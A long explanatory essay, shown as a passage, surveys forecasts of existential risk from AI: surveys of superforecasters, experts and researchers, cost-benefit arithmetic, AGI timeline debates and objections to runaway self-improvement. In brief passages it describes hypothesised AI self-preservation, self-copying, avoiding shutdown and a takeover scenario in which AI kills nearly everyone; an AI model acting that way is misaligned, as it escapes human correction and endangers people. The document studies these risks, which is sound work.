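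In a companion survey of the public, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk from AI of 5%. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The wording probably affected superforecasters and experts less, because superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and most of the experts already had settled views, but nobody in the discussion knew how much less.

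Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument, even with money offered for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more on distant questions, where they didn't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As evidence, they report that people strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

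Thirty-eight of the 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. They had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did, compared with the experts' 8.6%. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't establish that they are also right about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, which included energy and weapons, and accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with views on existential risk. The AI results are a good reason to discount the superforecasters' doubts about the arrival of powerful AI, but a weaker reason to discount doubts about what happens afterwards.

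### Why two months of argument changed so little

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study, in April and May 2023, with people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with eleven concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the experts. The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", events that would settle part of the disagreement, usually by 2030. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarizes the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

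The median skeptic initially estimated a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Ignorance doesn't explain the result very well. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments accurately. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. These skeptics differ from those in the 2022 figures, who seemed to doubt that AGI would arrive in time.

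The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to become far more capable than people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450.

The two groups' forecasts are much closer over a thousand years. Skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 0.12% forecast for 2100, because that question covered a narrower range of outcomes. But the 30% forecast shows that the skeptics don't think AI is harmless.

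The participants tried hard to find facts that would soon be known and could explain perhaps half of their remaining disagreement, but they largely failed. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Evidence that would change one side's view often wouldn't change the other's, because the skeptics cared most about such demonstrations and about lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research.

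The institute traces some of this disagreement to more basic assumptions. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived and put more trust in long theoretical arguments. Neither starting point is silly, and eight weeks may be too short to change either.

The skeptics' comments show that a person can be called a skeptic and still be concerned about AI risk. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another objected to the label because they were concerned about the risk, even though their estimate was far lower than the other side's. A third saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were much too high.

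### What AI researchers answer

The best-known figure for AI researchers, a 5% chance of extinction or something as bad, comes from an October 2023 survey by Grace and her co-authors at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. They wrote to everyone they could find who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Of about 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. Most received an offer of $50. Grace and her colleagues gave different people different versions of the question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to see how much the wording mattered.

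| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way that AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe of that kind can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the respondents who read the narrower question gave higher answers, probably because naming a mechanism made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The difference is much smaller than the one in the public survey, but it suggests that many answers were rough impressions, and it would be a mistake to treat 5% as a measurement.

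In the same survey, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

Dietterich objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answers to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. This is a fair complaint about the question on AI's overall long-run impact, which includes the assumption. But the extinction questions in the table don't include it, so the objection doesn't explain the 5%. The question with the assumption also produced a lower mean for extremely bad outcomes, 9%,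 though it had a different format.

He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, and noted that nobody asked them to defend their predictions. This objection is harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that senior people who get a lot of email were less likely to reply. Grace replied in Scientific American that it's worth knowing whether AI researchers are concerned, and that at least one survey should ask. She and her co-authors looked for signs that the people who replied differed from those who didn't, and found none large enough to change the results much. That supports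 the survey as a record of what researchers say, but doesn't show that they are good forecasters, as Grace and her co-authors also acknowledge.

A more extreme sample shows how much the answers depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the first question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried about AI extinction than most.

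### Why researchers disagree

To learn the reasons behind such answers, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Participants rated nine statements about AI, said how well they knew certain technical terms, then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

The answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw future AI as a controllable tool. They thought it would have no goals of its own, that we could always turn it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the other expected an agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Those who knew AI safety terms were more often in the second cluster. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always just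 turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Participants who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible are less likely to read about it. When Field gave participants a five-minute passage to read, their views hardly changed. Such a short passage is a poor test, but the superforecasters who spent 80 hours on the subject hardly changed their views either.

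Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They evidently thought that people exaggerate the risks but that researchers should still worry about them.

Field's percentages are unlikely to be accurate for the whole profession, because the survey had only 111 self-selected respondents and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship program. The overlap is still large enough to show that the combination isn't rare.

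### Results from 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it describes in *Introducing LEAP*. The panel includes more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026 the organizers asked for the probability, under two scenarios, of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

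| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). They show how much a person's estimate can depend on how fast they expect progress to be, even when their view of the danger stays the same. Because the medians concern mass death rather than extinction, they aren't evidence that experts have become more worried since 2022.

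Superforecasters are the best-documented skeptics about extinction from AI, yet they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. This was slightly higher than the experts' 62% and well above the public's 35%. At the same time, 70% of the superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States overall over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

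Another recent study reports much higher figures. In Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that they gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance within five years. The institute's panel gave 1% at most for 2030. The two groups can't have meant the same thing by "catastrophic", because Noetel's 24 risks include discrimination and loss of privacy, and few people expect either to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction could therefore accept all of Noetel's figures.

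### What a small probability is worth

American policymakers value a life at around $10 million when they decide how much to spend on safety. This figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

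Using the same value, the one-time amount worth paying to reduce the risk of death from AI is roughly $10 million times the probability of death, times the share of that risk the spending removes.

| Risk of death from AI | Worth per person of removing it | Worth per person of halving it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | $0 |
| 0.00002% (Thorstad's overall estimate) | $2 | $1 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $5,000 |
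| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | $38,000 | $19,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Thorstad's figure was for permanent disempowerment rather than death, so the $2 is only an illustration, but it shows that some low probabilities are close to zero for practical purposes. An estimate of 0.1% is not that low. Someone who holds it disagrees with someone at 1% about how much to spend, whereas someone who puts the risk at zero thinks nothing should be spent.

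In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) works through the 1% case. He points out that $100,000 is more than the economy produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, it comes to about 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. His fuller economic model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he tries, even if it gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

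For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.3% risk would be worth $30,000 per person, but 4% of GDP is less than $4,000 per person. The country therefore gave up far less than this calculation would justify, perhaps because its measures removed only part of the risk, or because people don't value large shared risks this way.

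Above all, the calculation assumes that spending lowers the risk. A program that has no effect is worth nothing however high the risk is, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone and believes that no research could prevent it should spend as little on that research as someone who thinks the risk is zero. Jones therefore makes the 5% depend on how effective the spending would be. The investor Klement writes in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a blog post about the paper, that the model's recommended spending is still 5.9% of GDP a year if the measures cut the risk by only a fifth. But that fifth is an input to the model, and nobody has measured how much existential risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. A skeptic could reasonably accept the arithmetic and doubt the assumed reduction in risk.

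The calculation also applies a value derived from small, separate risks to a disaster that would strike everyone at once. It leaves out future generations, which would raise the total, and any benefits lost if safety measures delay useful AI, which would lower it. Nor does it compare AI safety with other uses of the money. If a vaccination program could prevent a death for $1 million, a safety program that costs $9 million per expected death avoided would pass Jones's test and still be the worse choice. A person who accepts that the risk exists may give it low priority for this reason.

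Someone can doubt one pathway and still believe the total risk is above zero. Jones's slides on the paper give two versions of existential risk, one of which is a person using AI to design a lethal virus. Someone who dismisses rogue AI would subtract its share of the probability but still have reason to pay for reducing the virus risk, though probably through different measures.

People who refuse to give a probability can still work out how high the risk would have to be for a safety measure to be worth buying. Suppose a measure costs $100 per person and would remove a tenth of the risk. It is worth buying if the risk of death is above 0.01%, because a tenth of 0.01% of $10 million is $100. Dietterich would only have to decide whether the risk is above 0.01% and whether the measure would remove a tenth of it, not whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

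## Doubts about when general AI will arrive

People who say that AGI isn't coming may mean that no machine could ever have general intelligence, that building AGI will take many decades or centuries, or that today's methods will stop improving before they produce it. These claims need different evidence, and the third implies only that AGI will be delayed until somebody finds better methods. Any of the three would be a reason to lower the 65% probability that Carlsmith gave to his first premise, that people will be able to build the dangerous kind of system by 2070.

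### Whether AGI is possible

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument against thinking machines. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. The argument has little to do with risk, because a system that designs a virus is equally dangerous whether or not it understands what it is designing.

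Some later arguments concern the limits of machines. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that the human brain is a complex system that mathematics can't model well enough to predict. Since a computer can run only mathematical models, they conclude that no computer will match human intelligence. Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a formal proof in 2024 that learning humanlike behavior from data is intractable, meaning that the computing power required grows too fast for any realistic machine to supply.

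Landgrebe and Smith's argument is mostly about copying the brain, but a machine doesn't have to copy the brain to do the same work. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected that the 2024 proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. Human behavior is full of regularities, which may make it much easier to learn than the proof allows. Evolution is a process without understanding, yet it produced general intelligence from ordinary matter, so anyone who claims AGI is impossible has to identify something about brains that engineers could never reproduce by any method. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that people a generation ago would have called much of today's AI impossible. This proves nothing about AGI, but it's a good reason to be wary of calling it impossible.

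### The case for a long wait

The history of AI better supports the view that AGI is possible but distant. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* recounts that the field's founders, when seeking money for their 1956 conference, told the Rockefeller Foundation they expected a two-month study by ten men to produce "a significant advance" in areas such as language, self-improvement and creativity. It took more than sixty years to build computers that could hold a decent conversation.

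The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tried to explain such mistakes in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She thought researchers were too quick to see success at a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence. They also assumed that whatever people find hard must be hard for machines, and used words like "understand" that made programs sound more capable than they were. She thought they also treated intelligence as something that happens only in the brain, when it may depend on having a body and emotions.

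Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that machines do well at some things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things a small child does easily, such as picking up a toy. One explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, but very little time to improve algebra. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, used the paradox to argue that general AI will take a long time to arrive, in a debate with his colleague Matthew Barnett. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil pointed to slow progress in common sense, physical tasks and agency, the ability to pursue a goal over time. He expected AI to push American economic growth above 5% a year only around 2055 to 2060, while Barnett expected it between 2035 and 2040.

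Not every skeptic accepts the paradox, which Narayanan called "neither true nor useful" in January 2026. But AI's progress since the debate fits Erdil's view fairly well, because AI has solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics and still can't fold laundry at human speed.

### The case that current methods will stall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks generalize poorly to situations unlike the examples they learned from, which makes them unreliable. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he doubted that larger networks would fix this and recommended combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

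Yann LeCun thinks text contains too little information about how objects behave, which a cat learns by watching and moving among them. In 2022 he proposed building AI around a "world model", which would predict the consequences of possible actions so that the system could plan. He has also given a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good, and these errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of staying correct. When *e* is 1%, that chance is 37% for an answer of 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

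Narayanan and Kapoor questioned the evidence for continued progress in their June 2024 essay *AI scaling myths*. The "scaling laws" that AI companies relied on describe how much better a model gets at predicting the next word as it gets more data and computing power. Users care about what a model can do, and there is no law for predicting which abilities will appear as it gets better at predicting words. Developers were also running short of good text to train on. Narayanan and Kapoor thought there was virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

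Events have weakened LeCun's formula the most. Its arithmetic is correct, but models learned to notice their mistakes and backtrack, so an early error often doesn't ruin the answer. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. It took 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). A system whose errors accumulated as LeCun described could hardly have done that.

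The shortage of text didn't stop progress either. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it more carefully and generated artificial text in better ways.

Narayanan and Kapoor's literal claim is harder to judge, because companies did not rely on scaling alone. They also trained models by rewarding correct answers, gave them more time to reason, and built software that lets them act as agents. A skeptic can fairly say that the methods of 2022 were not enough. But anyone who concluded in 2022 or 2024 that AI progress was about to level off was wrong. The risk depends on what AI can do, whichever method produced it.

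### How the forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

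| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers (median of over 1,000, December 2024) | AI solves an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
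| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Authors of the scenario *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |

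The three hours in the table is how long a skilled person would need for the task. On the programming test, the average expert, superforecaster and member of the public all gave lower figures than Todd, so their forecasts were even further off.

The mathematics forecast was the worst. The median researcher expected it to take about 30 years, and it took less than two. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes how an Anthropic mathematician used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and how other people checked the proof by computer within days.

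Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge. The misses are also less independent than they look in the table. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's own early forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. If other forecasters did the same, many of the misses come from the same mistake.

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. So the record is strong evidence against the view that AI's abilities would grow slowly, but much weaker evidence against the view that they would spread slowly through the economy.

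### Steven Pinker's predictions

The psychologist Steven Pinker has publicly doubted AI's progress for years. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a debate about AI risk. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, and Alexander replied with a list of Pinker's earlier predictions.

Alexander traces Pinker's doubts to 2019, when GPT-2 was new. In 2022 the two men joined an email discussion about whether larger language models would become much more capable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that GPT-3's blunders impressed Pinker and Marcus more than its abilities did. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right, while Pinker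 guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 was able to answer the trophy question correctly.

In 2023 Pinker observed that current models couldn't tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening must have been alive in the afternoon. He wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially" three years before the Navier–Stokes solution.

Alexander chose these examples to win an argument, and "exponentially" is too vague to score properly. But the predictions were wrong in the same direction, and Pinker has partly conceded the point. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported. He also hadn't expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. On extinction, he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". This is consistent with his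 concessions because his main objections concern what intelligence is and what a machine would want.

Alexander says that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below human ability. This is a good reply to someone who is confident that progress will stall at such a point. It doesn't show that the limit is far above human ability, since nobody has a compelling argument for that either.

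Forecasts that general AI will arrive soon deserve the same scrutiny. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a superintelligent AI eventually kills nearly everyone. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) pointed out in late November that the year Alexander and his co-authors considered most likely for such systems to arrive was about six weeks away, though it acknowledged that their median dates were later. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. If no such system arrives by the end of 2027, that will count against Alexander and his co-authors, but not nearly as much as the mathematics results count against the researchers who said 2054.

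Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a worse error in 2016, when he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. He now calls this "way early", according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece. He explained that hospitals ordered more scans when they became cheaper to read, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who disliked people and did nothing but read scans. Hinton says American regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, so he was much more accurate about the technology than about the profession.

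### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's 2040

Patel was once fairly cautious about timelines. On an earlier episode of the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and at the start of 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

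Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from a high school competition. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel expects models to improve similarly at AI research because computers can check many of its results too.

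Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, remains more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published two weeks later, his median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10–20% chance that AI research will speed itself up enough to produce extreme superintelligence within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, puts that chance above 50%. They differ mostly over how much AI can accelerate AI research without more computer chips.

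Erdil's estimate is also much closer than it was. In the LessWrong dialogue *AI Timelines*, he said his median for automating all remote jobs had moved from 40 years away to 30, and he still estimated about 30 years when he later appeared on Patel's podcast. His 2040 date is 14 years away and is for full automation, which sounds at least as demanding as automating remote jobs.

A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their estimate should already include any change they expect. If someone's dates keep moving earlier, there's some reason to suspect that the dates are still too late. But the definitions vary, and two large revisions by one person are weak evidence. The people with the shortest timelines haven't been proven right yet either, since neither AGI nor superintelligence has arrived.

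### Whether a distant danger can wait

If Erdil is right, or if AGI is as far as a century away, preparing for it now may seem unnecessary. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, made this argument in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Stuart Russell, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, replies that the comparison with overpopulation on Mars misdescribes what people are doing. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are already spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. Russell suggests that a better comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there. The original comparison also assumes that the problem would be easy to manage when it came. Overpopulation on Mars would build up slowly and visibly, but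 it's far from certain that trouble with AI would.

When to start preparing depends on when the danger will arrive and how long preparation will take. If making advanced AI safe requires 15 years of research, and AGI arrives on Erdil's median date of 2040, the research should have started in 2025. Nobody knows how long the research will take, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy warn that it may take longer than the time available. They add that even a gradual transition to superintelligence might last only ten or twenty years, which is short for a change that would affect every part of society.

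Uncertainty about the date makes waiting even riskier. Someone who trusted the 2024 survey of researchers and planned to start preparing for AI mathematicians ten years before the median date would have started in 2044. A median also doesn't show the chance of an early arrival. Erdil's median is 14 years away, but he still gives a 10–20% chance of extreme superintelligence within three years. He and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a workable plan whichever of them is right.

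The most reasonable argument for waiting to work on AI safety is that early work may be useless. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safeguards for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. This was a serious objection in 2015, when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like and researchers who guessed wrong could waste years. It is much weaker now that researchers can run experiments on systems that write software and prove theorems. Future systems may work differently, but some of what researchers learn from today's will probably carry over.

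A long timeline can still affect which measures make sense. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, and a pause would cost far more than a research program. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 can, without contradiction, fund safety research today and oppose a pause until the danger is closer.

### The doubts that survive

The claim that AGI is centuries away has lost most of its support. It was based on the field's slow progress in its first sixty years and on a list of things machines couldn't do. Machines can now do many of the intellectual tasks on that list. Predictions that language models would soon stop improving have also been wrong so far.

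Doubts about how *general* current systems are have held up better. Patel is confident about 2030, but he says that today's models are still worse than people at almost everything and lack basic abilities to learn. He observes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. Patel once asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won Olympiad gold would simply be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and three years later, in the interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel called that answer wise and correct. Mitchell's warning about narrow success therefore still applies, even though the successes are far larger than those she had in mind.

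The philosopher Toby Ord raised a similar doubt about mathematics in 2026, writing that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of inquiry. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. AI may not need to ask its own questions to be powerful or dangerous if it can get this far by answering other people's.

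The reliability of AI agents is also unsettled. Narayanan and Kapoor published work in February 2026 on the gap between what agents can do and what they do dependably, and in August they reported from two case studies that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. These claims are about particular systems, and a few months of progress could overturn them. Such doubts need a date, because people have often kept saying that AI can't do something after it became able to.

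Erdil's view that full automation is more than a decade away is therefore still reasonable, though he has less room for error than he had in 2025. Marcus also still expects slower progress than the AI companies do. But he called an insider's account of thinking at two leading labs, published in September 2026, "disconcerting (and plausible)", though he disagreed about the timing, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan has argued that something like AGI may already be here, yet in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he compares the chance of extinction by AI to the chance that aliens will land tomorrow. His doubts concern what AI would do after it arrived, so a change in timelines would not affect them.

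## Doubts about runaway self-improvement

A person who expects AI to match the best human researchers within a few years may still doubt that runaway self-improvement would follow. In the 1960s I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

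Good's "unquestionably" is open to doubt, because a machine that can improve itself might need longer for each improvement than for the last, and progress would then slow down even with no humans involved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates several ideas that Good treated as one. AI research is automatable when AI can do it as well as people at the same cost. Progress is self-sustaining when it keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion, strictly defined, takes capabilities to infinity in a finite time. No real machine will be infinitely capable, so in practice the strict definition describes progress that keeps getting faster until it meets some limit the model left out. A skeptic can accept that AI research will be automatable and still doubt that it will become self-sustaining.

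### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts the stronger claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines would then grow at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude beyond ours. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

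Thorstad thinks a claim this unusual needs unusually strong evidence, and that a short stretch of fast growth isn't enough. World population, for example, had been growing faster and faster when a famous 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's main empirical argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s they approved less than one. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which found that the research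 needed to keep computer chips improving at their usual pace rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the easy ideas are running out no matter who looks for them.

Research productivity did fall, but the chip figures support his conclusion less well than they seem to. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the period, which multiplied it by about three million. Research grew eighteen-fold, which is only about four doublings. If chips had been doing their own research, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research, their ability to do research would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the problem. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with runaway self-improvement.

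Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth gets no faster, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. There are also physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits mean that growth will eventually stop, but it could stop far above the human level. Software can also improve without smaller transistors. Cunningham and his co-authors note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

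His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady, linear gains in rating. But the rating scale is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should outscore them about ten to one, and a player rated 800 points above should do so about a hundred to one, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds. Whether progress looks linear or explosive depends partly on the unit, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

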